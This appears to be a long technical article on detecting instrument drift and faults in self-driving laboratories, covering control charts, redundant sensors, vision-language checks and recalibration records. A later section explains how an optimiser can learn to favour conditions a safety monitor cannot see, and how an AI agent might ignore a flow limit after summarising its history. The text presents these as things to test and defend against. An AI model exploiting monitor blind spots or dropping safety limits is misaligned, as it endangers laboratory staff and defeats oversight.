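The first sum grows when readings are too high, and the second grows when they are too low. An alarm sounds when either sum exceeds a limit *h*. The allowance *k* pulls both sums back towards zero while nothing is wrong. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the best *k* is half the shift the laboratory wants to detect. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, a shift of one standard deviation adds an average of 0.5 to one of the sums at each sample, so that sum reaches 5 after about ten samples.

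The EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) chart averages the readings and gives recent ones more weight:

*z*ₙ = *λx*ₙ + (1 − *λ*)*z*ₙ₋₁, starting from *z*₀ = *μ*.

It raises an alarm when *z*ₙ leaves the range

*μ* ± *Lσ*√{[*λ*/(2 − *λ*)][1 − (1 − *λ*)²ⁿ]}.

A small *λ* makes the chart behave like a CUSUM and a large one makes it behave like a Shewhart chart.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, compares how many samples each chart needs on average before it signals. The table adds how long that takes with one control sample every six hours. The EWMA chart uses *λ* = 0.2 and *L* = 2.938.

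| Shift in the readings | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 samples, 93 days | 465 samples, 116 days | 465 samples, 116 days |
| 0.5*σ* | 155 samples, 39 days | 38 samples, 9.5 days | 40 samples, 10 days |
| 1*σ* | 44 samples, 11 days | 10 samples, 2.6 days | 10 samples, 2.6 days |
| 2*σ* | 6.3 samples, 1.6 days | 4.0 samples, 1.0 day | 3.7 samples, 0.9 days |
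| 3*σ* | 2.0 samples, 0.5 days | 2.6 samples, 0.6 days | 2.4 samples, 0.6 days |

The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and raises fewer false alarms. Some shifts take much longer than average to detect. On a Shewhart chart, each sample has a 2.3 per cent chance of revealing a shift of this size, so one such shift in ten would still be undetected after 25 days. The Shewhart chart detects very large shifts slightly faster, and laboratories can run it alongside a CUSUM.

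The chapter illustrates the difference with 15 simulated readings, the last eight taken after the process shifted by about 1.3 standard deviations. None of the 15 crosses the Shewhart limits. The EWMA chart raises an alarm at the third reading after the shift, and the CUSUM chart at the fifth.

After a repair, the laboratory can start both CUSUM sums at *h*/2 instead of zero, in case the repair didn't work. This cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 samples to 6.4, and raises the false alarm rate only slightly, to one in 430 samples.

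All these figures assume that the laboratory knows *μ* and *σ*. If it estimates *μ* from its first 16 control samples, which takes four days, the estimate will typically be off by a quarter of a standard deviation. This error affects the chart in the same way as a real shift of that size. According to JMP, a statistics software company, a CUSUM then raises an alarm after 139 samples on average. That is about one false alarm every five weeks instead of every 16 or 17.

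### Drift that stays below the threshold

The table describes sudden shifts, but many instruments drift gradually. In the earlier example, the vessel thermometer's readings drifted down by 0.5 °C a week, and the laboratory had a margin of 5 °C. Suppose the laboratory checks this thermometer every six hours against a substance with a known melting point, and that the check has a standard deviation of 1 °C.

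Without noise, the CUSUM would stay at zero for the first week, until the error exceeded the allowance of 0.5 °C. It would reach 5 after about 13 days, when the thermometer would read 0.9 °C too low and more than 4 °C of the margin would remain. With noise, the alarm would usually come a little sooner. A laboratory can check its own settings with Knoth's *Statistical Process Control* (2024), a free software package that can calculate the average delay under gradual drift.

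A drift that stops early is harder to find. By JMP's figures, a Shewhart chart takes 281 samples (about ten weeks) to detect a permanent error of a quarter of a standard deviation, and a CUSUM takes 139 (about five weeks). A smaller *k* would find the error sooner but would respond more slowly to large shifts. An error of this size is harmless for this vessel if *σ* is 1 °C, but would use up 2 °C of the safety margin if *σ* is 8 °C. A laboratory should therefore choose a check precise enough for its safety margin before it adjusts the chart.

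A chart can also miss drift if the software keeps updating the reference value. If the software recalculates *μ* every Monday from the previous week's controls, the chart compares each week only with the one before. The thermometer could drift down by 0.5 °C a week for ten weeks, and the chart would never show a deviation of more than about half a degree. The reference should stay fixed until somebody recalibrates the instrument.

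### Redundant sensors

Control samples test equipment only at intervals. A second sensor can check every reading, and a growing difference between the two shows that at least one is wrong. A third sensor is needed to suggest which one. The software can then use the middle of the three readings, which stays close to the truth if only one sensor fails.

Comparing sensors works poorly for common-cause errors, which affect several sensors at once. If two of the conventional type N thermocouples that Tucker and colleagues tested sat side by side, the average fall of 2.7 °C in their readings would cancel out when the software compared them. The difference between the two readings would average zero, with a standard deviation of only about 1.8 °C. If a third sensor of a more stable type read correctly, the two drifting ones would outvote it.

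Engineers often describe the problem using a beta factor, the fraction of failures that affect both devices. Suppose each sensor has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty. If the faults are independent, the chance that both are faulty is 1 in 10,000. With a beta factor of 10 per cent, that chance rises to about 1 in 900.

The second sensor should therefore work on a different principle, have a separate power supply, and be calibrated independently. An infrared sensor ages differently from a thermocouple, and heater power can serve as a further check.

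### Comparing results with predictions

*Safe-SDL* builds its digital twin into a protocol called CRUTD, which handles every operation as a transaction. The planning software submits a request (Create), and the system reserves the equipment and records the sensor readings (Read). The system then simulates the operation (Undergo) and checks the simulated path against the safety limits (Test). If the path passes, the equipment carries out the operation (Do). A final Confirm step checks that the result matches the target within a set tolerance. If it doesn't, the system records an aborted operation and starts recovery, so that later plans aren't based on incorrect information about the laboratory.

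What the Confirm step can detect depends on what it measures. A system that confirmed a dose from the position of the pump's motor would miss the worn pump in the catalyst example, but one that weighed the vessel before and after dosing would find the shortfall on the first day.

Checking operations one at a time can still miss slow wear. Suppose the tolerance is 5 per cent, each weighing has a standard deviation of 1 per cent, and the pump's dose falls by 1 per cent each week. Nearly every dose would pass for the first month, but a CUSUM of the differences between requested and measured doses would detect a 1 per cent shortfall after about ten doses. The laboratory would need no new equipment, only a record of every difference, including those within tolerance.

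If the twin's predictions keep diverging from the observations, the laboratory may restrict operations under *Safe-SDL* until someone finds out whether the model or a sensor is at fault. But continuously updating the twin creates the same problem as a moving reference value. If the software adjusts the twin to fit a drifting sensor, the predictions will match the readings again and hide the drift. Keeping a copy of the twin from the last calibration would preserve the difference.

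The optimiser's surrogate model can serve as a predictor too. For each new result *y*, the software calculates a standardised error,

*e* = (*y* − *μ*(*x*))/√(*s*²(*x*) + *σ*²),

where *μ*(*x*) and *s*(*x*) are the model's prediction and its standard deviation before it has seen the result, and *σ* is the measurement noise. If the model is right, these errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, so the laboratory can plot them on the same charts as control samples. In the earlier example of nine yields of 70 per cent followed by one of 60, the tenth result has a standardised error of about −9.5, far outside the Shewhart limits.

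The software can also count the results that fall outside the model's 90 per cent intervals. It should find about four in every 40, and would find nine or more by chance less than 2 per cent of the time.

The clearest evidence of a fault comes from recipes close to ones that the laboratory has already run several times. If the optimiser's prediction errors grow on these recipes, the equipment or the materials have probably changed. The optimiser also deliberately tests recipes for which its model has little data, so large errors on those can occur even when the equipment hasn't changed.

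### Cameras and vision-language models

Several laboratories use cameras and vision-language models to catch faults that charts of control samples won't reveal, such as a vial on the floor. These models can answer questions about images. CRESt, a materials discovery platform that MIT News described in September 2025, uses cameras and these models to monitor experiments, detect problems and suggest corrections.

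LIRA, from the University of Liverpool, is more informative about measured performance. After a robot puts down a rack or plate, a camera takes a picture and the model checks whether the object is in place. If it isn't, the model determines which way it has moved and whether the robot can correct it. The robot can push back a rack that has shifted sideways and then check again, but it stops and calls a person if the rack has rotated.

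*Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (Zhou, Veeramani and colleagues, 2025) reports training a small vision-language model on pictures from a set of 540 correctly and incorrectly placed objects. After training, the model answered correctly in 97.9 per cent of test cases, up from 42.9 per cent. A conventional image classifier trained on the same pictures reached 86.3 per cent. In 200 further tests, people moved racks and plates to create errors, and the system failed five times. Three of the failures involved a rack for the laboratory's nuclear magnetic resonance instrument, where a cluttered background made errors hard to recognise.

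These figures combine missed errors with false alarms, and the difference matters in long campaigns. One run of the workflow takes 873 seconds and includes 11 checks, so the system would make about 1,090 checks a day. If it wrongly rejected 2.5 per cent of correct placements, it would raise about 27 false alarms a day. Real errors seem to be rare. In an eight-hour test, the robot made 600 transfers without a failure, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.5 per cent. Even at that rate, the robot would make only five or six errors a day, so most alarms would be false. The automatic second check would remove some of the false alarms, but only where the model didn't make the same mistake on the second picture.

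*BioMARS*, a 2025 system for biology experiments, offers one way to reduce the burden. A fast image model compares each step with a library of 23 robot actions in under a second. If it finds an anomaly, a slower vision-language model compares the picture with an ideal image of that step. Requiring both models to agree should reduce false alarms, but it also lets more errors through. If each model independently catches 95 per cent of errors, the pair catches about 90 per cent.

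The more recent *LabRobFail* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of faults, though in simulation. It simulated more than 20,000 robot operations in chemistry laboratories and introduced failures such as slipping glassware, skipped steps and badly aimed movements. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, was right 52.3 per cent of the time about whether something had gone wrong, which is little better than guessing if half of the recordings contain a failure. Newer general-purpose models may do better, but a smaller model that the team trained on the simulated failures reached 90.8 per cent.

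The trained model's accuracy fell to 71.0 per cent when both the objects and the surroundings were new. Its ability to identify the moment of failure fell further, from 77.2 to 41.4 per cent. Laboratories also change during a long campaign. When somebody buys different vials, moves an instrument or leaves a fingerprint on the lens, the camera system may get worse without any visible sign, so it needs its own control samples. For example, the robot could deliberately put an empty rack in the wrong place once a day to check that the system reports the error.

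The robots also performed better when the same model supervised them and suggested corrections. The largest gain was in pouring, where one control program went from 8 successes in 25 attempts to 12. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain a difference that large, although all eight combinations of task and control program improved.

### Quality control inside the optimiser

A fault that is obvious in the raw data can also disappear when a program reduces a spectrum to one number for the optimiser, such as the position of the highest peak. *Active oversight and quality control in standard Bayesian optimization for autonomous experiments* (Harris, Vasudevan and Liu, 2024) gives the example of two light-emitting materials whose highest peaks are at 415 and 418 nanometres. The optimiser would treat them as nearly the same, but the shapes of their spectra show that different physical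 processes are at work.

The Oak Ridge National Laboratory team added a second Gaussian process to score the quality of the raw data. The software compares each spectrum with a reference spectrum, and the second model learns to predict how similar the spectra from untried conditions will be. The optimiser cannot run experiments where the predicted similarity is below 0.3. In a simulated search with heavy noise in part of the range, an ordinary optimiser ran many of its 50 experiments in the noisy part, while the new one learned to avoid it.

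Another version uses an expert's judgement instead of the reference spectrum. After every nine experiments, an expert scores the latest spectra from 1 to 10, and the optimiser avoids conditions with a predicted score of 3 or less. This helps when nobody knows in advance what bad data will look like. But at ScatterLab's pace of 17 minutes per experiment, an expert would have to score spectra every two and a half hours, day and night.

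The method suits faults that depend on the recipe, such as a mixture too cloudy to measure. It suits drift less well because it links poor data to the recipe and not to the date. If a lamp fails for a day, the recipes tested that day get low scores, and the optimiser may avoid them even after the lamp works again. Control samples would help, since a failed control shows that the recipe wasn't the cause.

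A more recent proposal, *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), moves the checks out of the optimiser and into a safety monitor that runs separately from the planning model. The monitor keeps running during waiting periods, such as while a reaction cools. It calculates how far each quantity is from its limit, divides that margin by a fixed scale so that temperatures, forces and distances are comparable, and acts on the smallest result. Missing or outdated sensor readings also trigger a safe response.

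They also warn against treating consistency as evidence of accuracy. A worn pump can deliver 0.8 millilitres every time with almost no variation and still miss its target volume, so a laboratory should report the average error along with the spread. The complete system has not yet been tested on real hardware.

### A discovery or a fault

It is difficult to decide how Oak Ridge's method should handle unexpected spectra because, as Harris and colleagues note, they may result from noise, an outlier or new physics. An optimiser will miss some discoveries if it avoids every unexpected spectrum, but if it treats them all as valid, it may spend weeks following up a false signal, such as one caused by a bubble in a measuring cell.

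A laboratory can use three checks, roughly from cheapest to most expensive, to tell whether an unexpected result is real or comes from a fault or chance. The first is to repeat the experiment. If the result doesn't recur, the likely cause was a one-off fault or chance. If it does recur, it may be real, or the fault may still be there, so the laboratory runs a control sample. If the control gives the wrong result, the equipment is probably at fault. If the control is normal, the laboratory measures the unexpected sample on a second instrument that works on a different principle. In the case *Safe-SDL* describes, a second measurement by nuclear magnetic resonance revealed the by-product that the mass spectrometer had missed.

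An example with invented numbers shows how much each step adds. Suppose 90 of 100 surprising results come from faults and 10 are real.

| Step | Faults that remain | Real effects that remain | Chance that the result is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Recurs when repeated | 27 | 9.5 | 26% |
| Control sample is normal | 5.4 | 9.4 | 64% |
| Second instrument agrees | 0.5 | 8.9 | 94% |

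The table assumes that 30 per cent of faults persist through the repeat, 20 per cent of those leave the control unaffected, and 10 per cent of those that remain also mislead the second instrument. Repeating the experiment on the same equipment is often the only check, and a fault is still the more likely explanation afterwards.

A result can pass all three checks and still be misleading. A furnace running 15 °C too hot may make a new material that both instruments identify correctly, but the recorded recipe won't produce it anywhere else. A control recipe that hardly depends on temperature would not reveal the temperature error. Before announcing a discovery, the laboratory should remake the sample in a different furnace with fresh reagents.

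If a surprising result was dangerous, such as an unexplained jump in temperature or pressure, the laboratory should check its sensors with a control sample before repeating the experiment. Any repeat should use a much smaller quantity, with a person present.

While the checks are under way, the software should keep the result but leave it out of the optimiser's data. Surprisingly poor results need the same treatment as surprisingly good ones. An optimiser tends to repeat a recipe with an unusually high yield, so an error there has a fair chance of being found, but it may never retest a recipe that failed because of a clogged line.

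### Too many alarms

Each additional monitor adds false alarms. One CUSUM chart with a control sample every six hours raises a false alarm about every 116 days. Twenty independent charts raise one about every six days, and a hundred raise more than five a week. Before the freezers failed in Stockholm, staff had got used to dismissing false alarms. *Safe-SDL* warns that too much information makes operators less vigilant, and recommends highlighting anomalies and decisions while hiding routine status messages.

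When an alarm concerns only data quality, the equipment can check it before alerting anyone. After each CUSUM alarm, the robot could immediately measure nine more control samples and alert a person only if their average has moved by more than half a standard deviation in the direction of the alarm. This would confirm about 93 per cent of real shifts of one standard deviation but only 7 per cent of false alarms. With twenty charts, a person would receive a false alarm about every three months instead of every six days. The extra samples would take the dye robot about 45 minutes.

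An alarm about a possible hazard shouldn't require nine samples. The equipment should go to a safe state before the investigation begins. None of this monitoring replaces the regular tests of the interlocks.

Zhang and colleagues propose that laboratories report how often limits were exceeded, what share of hazardous actions the monitor stopped, how often it blocked normal actions, and how long the equipment took to reach a safe state after a failure. The shares of hazardous and normal actions blocked are useful only together, since a monitor that blocks everything stops every hazard. The laboratory has to introduce faults on purpose to measure them, because a month without alarms could mean that nothing went wrong or that the monitor doesn't work.

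### Monitors that share the planner's mistakes

Common-cause errors affect software as well as sensors. Suppose the planning software makes a dangerous mistake in 1 per cent of its decisions and the monitor misses 10 per cent of such mistakes. If the two are independent, 1 decision in 1,000 is both dangerous and undetected. If the monitor uses the same faulty thermometer or the same surrogate model as the planner, it may miss nearly all the mistakes from that source, and the figure can approach 1 in 100.

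Using a second language model as the monitor doesn't solve this if it reads the same notes. After reading that the new batch is less reactive, it would probably accept a dose of 1.25 millilitres of catalyst. The monitor would be more useful if it received the weight of each dose and the control results without the agent's explanation. Even the separate monitor that Zhang and colleagues describe depends on the temperature reading it receives, so a drifting thermometer would mislead it.

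The search can make a shared weakness worse. If the software records every experiment that the monitor stops as a failure, the optimiser learns to avoid conditions that trigger alarms. It will then avoid some dangerous conditions, as intended, but it will also favour conditions where the monitor can't detect a hazard, because experiments there still appear to succeed. A laboratory can look for this by running some control samples near the recipes the optimiser currently favours and measuring them with an instrument whose readings the optimiser never receives.

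## Recalibrating equipment and revalidating what was learned

Once a control sample has shown that a thermometer reads 2 °C too low, correcting the thermometer may take a few minutes, but finding all the results, notes and limits that relied on its readings can take much longer. The correction can also spoil recipes that worked well with the faulty thermometer.

### Calibration, adjustment, verification and revalidation

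In everyday speech, "calibration" refers to several tasks that metrologists distinguish. Suppose a laboratory compares a reactor's thermometer with a reference at exactly 140 °C, and the thermometer reads 138 °C.

- Calibration measures the difference and its uncertainty. The thermometer reads 2 °C too low, give or take 0.3 °C.
- Adjustment changes the thermometer or its software so that it reads 140 °C.
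- Verification compares the error with a limit. If the laboratory allows 1 °C, the unadjusted thermometer fails.
- Revalidation is renewed testing that equipment, a model or a procedure is still fit for its use after time or change. Here the laboratory would test whether recipes developed with this thermometer still work.

Revalidation is necessary because the adjustment changes the process. While the thermometer read 2 °C too low, the controller held the vessel at 142 °C when the software requested 140 °C. After the adjustment, the same request produces 140 °C. If the reaction works best at 142 °C, correcting the thermometer lowers the yield.

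An automatic calibration routine should save the error it found before it adjusts the equipment. If it overwrites the old correction, the laboratory loses its best evidence of how wrong the earlier results were. The routine also needs a limit on how much it may correct. A pump with a worn seal might need a correction of 2 per cent one month, 6 the next and 14 the month after. Each adjustment restores the dose, but the seal is still failing, and a person should inspect the pump long before the correction reaches 25 per cent.

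### Setting the interval from the instrument's record

ILAC-G24/OIML D 10, a joint guideline from the international organisations for laboratory accreditation and legal metrology, describes several ways to decide when to recalibrate. The laboratory sets the first interval by judgement, considering factors such as the manufacturer's advice and how heavily the instrument will be used, then adjusts it according to the result of each calibration. In the simplest method, known as the staircase, the laboratory lengthens the interval if the error is well within the permitted limit, for example below 80 per cent of it, and shortens the interval if the error exceeds the limit.

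Suppose a laboratory allows a thermometer an error of up to 2 °C. After four weeks the error is 0.6 °C, so the laboratory adjusts the thermometer and waits six weeks before checking it again. The error at that check is 1.0 °C, so the laboratory extends the interval to nine weeks. At the next check the error is 1.8 °C, which is within the limit but above 80 per cent of it, so the interval stays at nine weeks.

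The method has taken 19 weeks to collect three readings, which is longer than most campaigns. It also shortens the interval only after an error has exceeded the limit, when the results are already in doubt. For a temperature limit that protects people, the margin formula should therefore set the longest permitted interval, and the instrument's record should only shorten it. The guideline also describes frequent quick checks of the most important quantities, followed by a full calibration if a check fails. This approach suits a self-driving laboratory better, because a robot can run a quick check every few hours and build a record within days.

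A date on the calendar is only one possible reason to recalibrate.

| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Calibrate the thermometer every nine weeks | A knock in the second week |
| Use | Weigh the pump's doses after every 5,000 strokes | Ageing while the pump stands idle |
| Event | Check the robot's alignment after a repair or power cut | Gradual drift, and events that nobody recorded |
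| Alarm | Calibrate the plate reader when a control chart raises an alarm | Errors too small for the chart, or in parts that the control sample doesn't test |

Since each trigger misses different problems, a laboratory should recalibrate as soon as any of them applies. *First Practical Experiences Integrating Quantum Computers with HPC Resources* (Mansfield, Echavarria and colleagues, 2025) describes a quantum computer near Munich that combines several triggers. Its operators schedule routine recalibrations around users' work. The system also regularly runs standard test programs, and a poor result can mean it needs recalibrating. After a cooling failure, the processor needs a full calibration if it warmed above 1 kelvin, but below that most of the calibration survives and the automatic routine can often restore the rest.

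### A graph of calibrations

Calibrations often depend on one another. A laboratory may calibrate a pump by weighing what it dispenses, which works only if the balance is accurate. If the balance has drifted, the laboratory will adjust an accurate pump to deliver the wrong dose.

*Physical qubit calibration on a directed acyclic graph* (Kelly, O'Malley and colleagues, 2018) describes how a team at Google automated chains of dependent calibrations for quantum processors. Their program, Optimus, represents each calibration as a node in a network, with one-way links to the calibrations it depends on. Each node contains the settings to adjust, a quick test, a full calibration procedure, a tolerance and a timeout, which is the period after which the settings may have drifted enough to need a check. The team can estimate the timeout from operating data. The network can't contain loops, so if two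 calibrations depend on each other, the team alternates between them in coarse, medium and fine rounds.

The same structure would work for the pump. The balance is the root of the graph because its calibration depends on no other. The pump depends on the balance, and a control recipe depends on the pump, the thermometer and the plate reader.

Optimus starts with a state check, which uses only records and so costs no laboratory time. A calibration passes if it meets four conditions:

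1. It passed a quick test or a full calibration within its timeout.
2. It has no unresolved failure.
3. Nobody has recalibrated anything it depends on since its last test.
4. Everything it depends on also passes the state check.

Suppose the laboratory is about to run the control recipe. The balance passed a test with a reference mass three days ago and has a one-week timeout, so the program accepts it without a new measurement. The pump's one-day timeout has expired, so the pump is now the failed node closest to the root, and the program starts there.

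The program runs the data check, a quick test with as few measurements as possible. The robot dispenses three doses of 1 millilitre onto the balance. If they weigh what they should, the pump passes. If all three are about 4 per cent too small, the pump has drifted, and the program runs the full calibration and adjusts the pump. Only a full calibration may change a setting, because the quick test doesn't collect enough data to justify the change. The control recipe then fails its state check, since the program has just recalibrated something the recipe depends on. The robot therefore runs a control sample before it goes back to research.

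The three doses might instead come out at 0.3, 1.4 and 0.8 millilitres. No pump setting explains such a scatter, so the fault may be in something the pump calibration depends on. The records have turned out not to match the equipment, so the program stops relying on them and tests the balance even though it is within its timeout. If the balance has drifted, the program recalibrates it and returns to the pump. In a longer chain, if a dependency also gave meaningless data, the program would then test whatever that dependency relies on. Working backwards is usually quicker than recalibrating everything from the root.

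If every dependency passes, the program reports an error, which means either that the device is behaving abnormally, perhaps because of an air bubble in the pump, or that the graph lacks a dependency. Missing dependencies are the method's main weakness. If nobody has recorded that the plate reader's readings depend on room temperature, the plate reader will still pass its state check after the air conditioning breaks.

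Kelly and colleagues report using Optimus successfully on processors with several qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and say the approach applies to other equipment that needs careful calibration. They give no figures for the time Optimus saved or the faults it found, and no example from another field.

### Evidence from quantum processors

In later work on quantum processors, the best settings can change within hours, so a few months of operation can include hundreds of recalibrations.

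The 20-qubit computer near Munich ran for more than 100 days without anyone intervening in its calibration, and a chart covering 146 days shows steady performance. A quick recalibration takes 40 minutes and a full one takes 100, so a full recalibration every day would use about 7 per cent of the machine's time. Mansfield and colleagues include employees of the manufacturer, IQM, but their record of automatic calibration is still much longer than any published by a chemistry laboratory. The machine wasn't left entirely unattended, because somebody added about ten litres of liquid nitrogen every week and it had a day of maintenance about every six months. A stable room temperature also helped, because the signal cables are sensitive to it, and the team found it best to keep changes within 1 °C a day.

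*Qubit Health Analytics and Clustering for HPC-Integrated Quantum Processors* (2025) analyses 250 days of daily calibrations of a 20-qubit IQM processor. It notes that a drop in performance may mean either that the processor needs recalibrating or that its hardware is faulty, the same ambiguity as with the worn pump.

Experiments comparing operation with and without recalibration have been shorter. In *High-Precision Calibration Workflow Achieves Above 99.9% CZ Gate Fidelity* (2026), researchers monitored six pairs of qubits for nine hours with recalibration every half hour and for nine hours without it. Average error rates were lower with recalibration, especially for the qubits that fluctuated most. *Millisecond-Scale Calibration and Benchmarking of Superconducting Qubits* (2026) reports a similar benefit over six hours from recalibrating every 290 milliseconds.

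Frequent recalibration takes more time on larger machines. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Rules for Parallel Calibration and Drift-Resilient Maintenance*, estimate that calibrating 100 qubits one after another can take about 50 hours, by which time the first ones may have drifted again. Calibrating many at once is faster, but neighbouring operations can disturb one another. When the team calibrated two-qubit operations at the same time, the average control error was 0.91 per cent for operations close together and 0.61 per cent for those farther apart, compared with 0.54 per cent when each was calibrated alone.

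The team also worked out which settings to refresh most often. They tracked seven settings for 44 to 48 hours in part of a 66-qubit processor and calculated two numbers for each:

*D* = Δ/*σ*

*R* = error caused by Δ / permitted error

Δ is the typical drift in an hour, and *σ* is the uncertainty of one calibration. *D* indicates whether the drift is large enough to detect, and *R* is the share of the permitted error that an hour of drift uses up. Qubit frequency had the most detectable drift, with a *D* of 4.35, but its *R* was only 3.9 per cent. The coupling strength between qubits had a *D* of 2.58 and an *R* of 6.8 per cent, so it ranked first.

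A chemistry laboratory could calculate both numbers from its own calibration records, but it should change Wu and colleagues' rule of giving low priority to any setting with a *D* below 1. The earlier thermometer drifts by 0.5 °C a week, with a margin of 5 °C and a check that is accurate to 1 °C. Its *D* over a week is 0.5, so it would get low priority, although the drift uses up a tenth of the safety margin every week. For a safety limit, a low *D* and a high *R* mean that the laboratory needs a better check. The formula for Δ adds up the squares of successive changes, which suits random wandering. After 100 hours, a steady drift of the same hourly size would be ten times as large as the formula estimates.

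Automatic recalibration cut the average error of single-qubit operations on a 337-qubit processor from 0.023 to 0.011. The comparison was with the initial manual calibration, so it doesn't show how much the ranking contributed or whether a simple fixed schedule would have done as well.

All these methods interrupt the computation to recalibrate. *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (Google Quantum AI and Google DeepMind, 2025) avoids this by learning from the errors that the processor detects during normal operation. The software makes small trial changes to more than 1,000 settings and keeps moving towards those that produce fewer errors. When the researchers deliberately introduced drift, the rate of errors left after correction was 24 per cent lower than with fixed settings and 2.4 times as stable. When the software also adjusted the program that interprets the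 errors, these figures improved to 31 per cent and 3.5 times. In a separate test on a processor that experts had already tuned, it reduced the error rate by about another 20 per cent. But most trial settings are worse than the best found so far, so the search itself causes some errors.

Language-model agents have begun to do this work too. *Vibe Calibration* (2026) reports that an agent characterised 108 of a processor's 112 qubits without human help, four to five times as fast as people could. This was the processor's initial set-up, so the result doesn't show how well an agent would maintain one for months.

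### What does not carry over to chemistry

Quantum processors are unusually easy to recalibrate automatically. A qubit returns to its starting state within a fraction of a millisecond, so the machine can repeat a test thousands of times without using up any material. A chemical control experiment may take hours and consume reagents, and a reactor with deposits on its walls doesn't return to its starting state. A chemistry laboratory can therefore run far fewer checks and has to choose them more carefully.

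Physicists also know what curve a healthy qubit should produce, so Optimus can distinguish a shifted setting from meaningless data. For many chemical measurements, the expected result can only come from earlier runs on the same equipment. A quantum processor can check most of its operations using only its own signals, but a laboratory also needs references such as certified masses or substances with known melting points, and somebody has to restock them.

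A wrong temperature can also start a runaway reaction, which is more serious than the spoiled calculation caused by a wrong microwave pulse. Continuous trial changes like Google's would be reasonable for a detector's exposure time but reckless for the temperature of a vessel near its limit.

The dependency graph should carry over better than the speed or the numbers, because a pump calibration depends on a balance just as one qubit calibration depends on another. The graph can also include things other than equipment.

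### Tracing a failed check through the records

Surrogate models, agents' notes and safe limits learned from data all depend on experimental results, which depend on instruments. A laboratory can therefore treat each result, fit, note and limit as a node and apply the state check to all of them. A note is current only if the results behind it are valid, and those results are valid only if the instruments were in good order at the time. The laboratory must therefore record each result's calibration state, meaning which instruments produced it and the latest calibration of each.

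When an instrument fails a check, everything that relied on it since its last good check becomes suspect. In this invented example, a laboratory runs three experiments a day from 1 March and checks its reactor thermometer every two weeks, with a tolerance of 1 °C. The thermometer passes on 15 March but reads 2.5 °C too high on 29 March. By then the laboratory has done 84 experiments, the last 42 of them since the good check.

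| Date | Item | Action on 29 March |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Note: "Pump 2 draws in air after an idle weekend" | Keep |
| 12 March | Note: "Product darkens above 136 °C", which the agent marked as confirmed on 23 March | Keep the note but remove the confirmation |
| 15–29 March | Runs 43 to 84 | Mark as suspect and leave out of the fit |
| 22 March | Pump calibration by weighing | Keep |
| 25 March | Highest permitted setting raised from 138 to 142 °C, because pressure stayed low in runs 64 to 69 | Return to 138 °C before the next run |
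| 28 March | Surrogate model fitted to all runs so far | Refit to runs 1 to 42 |

The safe limit is the most urgent item. When the faulty thermometer showed 142 °C, the vessel was at 139.5 °C, so the tests did not show that pressure stays low at a true 142 °C. Once somebody corrects the thermometer, the same setting will heat the vessel above any temperature tested for the new limit. The laboratory should therefore withdraw the limit before it adjusts the thermometer.

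The software can then try to narrow down the suspect period. A vessel that is 2.5 °C cooler needs about 2 per cent less heater power to hold its temperature. If the power log shows a sudden fall of that size on 21 March, just after a technician replaced a fitting, runs 43 to 60 are probably sound and only the last 24 are affected. The yields of those 24 may also be correct, but for a lower temperature than the log shows. The software could change the recorded 140 °C to 137.5 °C and use the results again. If the power fell gradually, the correction would have to grow over the two weeks and would be less certain.

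A laboratory can recover more from some instrument faults than from others. If a plate reader was faulty, the robot can remeasure the samples, as long as the laboratory has kept them and they are stable. If a pump delivered the wrong doses and nobody weighed them, the laboratory may have no data to correct the records with.

Repeating all 24 runs would take eight days. It makes more sense to repeat the most important ones first, such as the best recipe, and then a random selection of the rest to test the correction. If ten runs chosen at random from the 24 all agree with the corrected records, it is unlikely that many of the others are wrong. If six of the 24 were still wrong, the chance of missing all six would be about 2 per cent. The selection should include poor results as well as good ones.

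The suspect data may also have influenced which experiments the software chose later, but that doesn't make the later results wrong. A measurement from 30 March is valid if the thermometer was accurate that day, even if a misleading model picked the recipe.

A fault near the root of the graph spreads much further. If the balance fails a monthly check, every pump calibration that used it that month is in doubt, along with every dose those pumps delivered. The balance should therefore be checked most often, even though it may be the most stable instrument in the room. Even good checks at the start and end of a period don't rule out a temporary fault in between.

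### Going back to an earlier version

Restoring the software to its state at the last good check is a good, quick emergency measure. In the example, the laboratory could return to the surrogate model and notes of 15 March within minutes. But it would also lose sound knowledge from the following two weeks, including the pump calibration of 22 March.

The old state may also be wrong for the present equipment. Suppose the saved notes include the agent's advice to use 25 per cent more catalyst, but a technician replaced the worn pump seal on 18 March. Restoring the notes would bring back a dose that is now too high. A restored version therefore needs the same state check as everything else, and the laboratory should keep any warnings recorded since 15 March.

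It is usually better to refit a surrogate model without the suspect runs, and refitting may take only minutes of computing. Notes are harder to repair because one sentence may combine sound and suspect results. The agent can rewrite such a note using only the valid records.

### Testing the agent again after a change

Programmers routinely run regression tests, which repeat old tasks after a change to check whether everything that used to work still does. A laboratory agent needs these tests when its language model, its prompt (the standing instructions) or its memory changes.

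The tests should include situations where a wrong decision would be dangerous. For example, one test could give the agent a long conversation that includes a temporary limit on reagent flow, force it to summarize the conversation, and then request a faster flow. Another could present a falling yield with evidence of both a new batch and a worn pump. The agent's commands should go to a simulator, and its notes from the tests should stay out of its working memory so it can't learn the answers.

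A language model may respond differently each time, so passing a test once is weak evidence that it will pass again. If an update causes the agent to ignore the flow limit in 10 per cent of cases, one trial has a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem, and the laboratory would need 29 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Running that many trials in a simulator is practical for a new model or prompt, which may come every few months, but less so for a memory that changes several times a day. The laboratory could instead run a short set of tests whenever a note in memory would change a dose, a temperature or a limit, and the full set once a week. Weekly tests would also help detect changes that a company hosting the model makes without telling users.

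The laboratory can also replay past experiments by giving the new version the old measurements and comparing its commands with the original ones. This takes few resources, but a replay is fully informative only until the first command that differs. After that, the recorded measurements reflect the old command, so the laboratory can't tell what would have happened under the new one. A surrogate model needs a different test, such as predicting the latest control samples and recent results that it was not fitted to.

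### An auditable laboratory, mostly on paper

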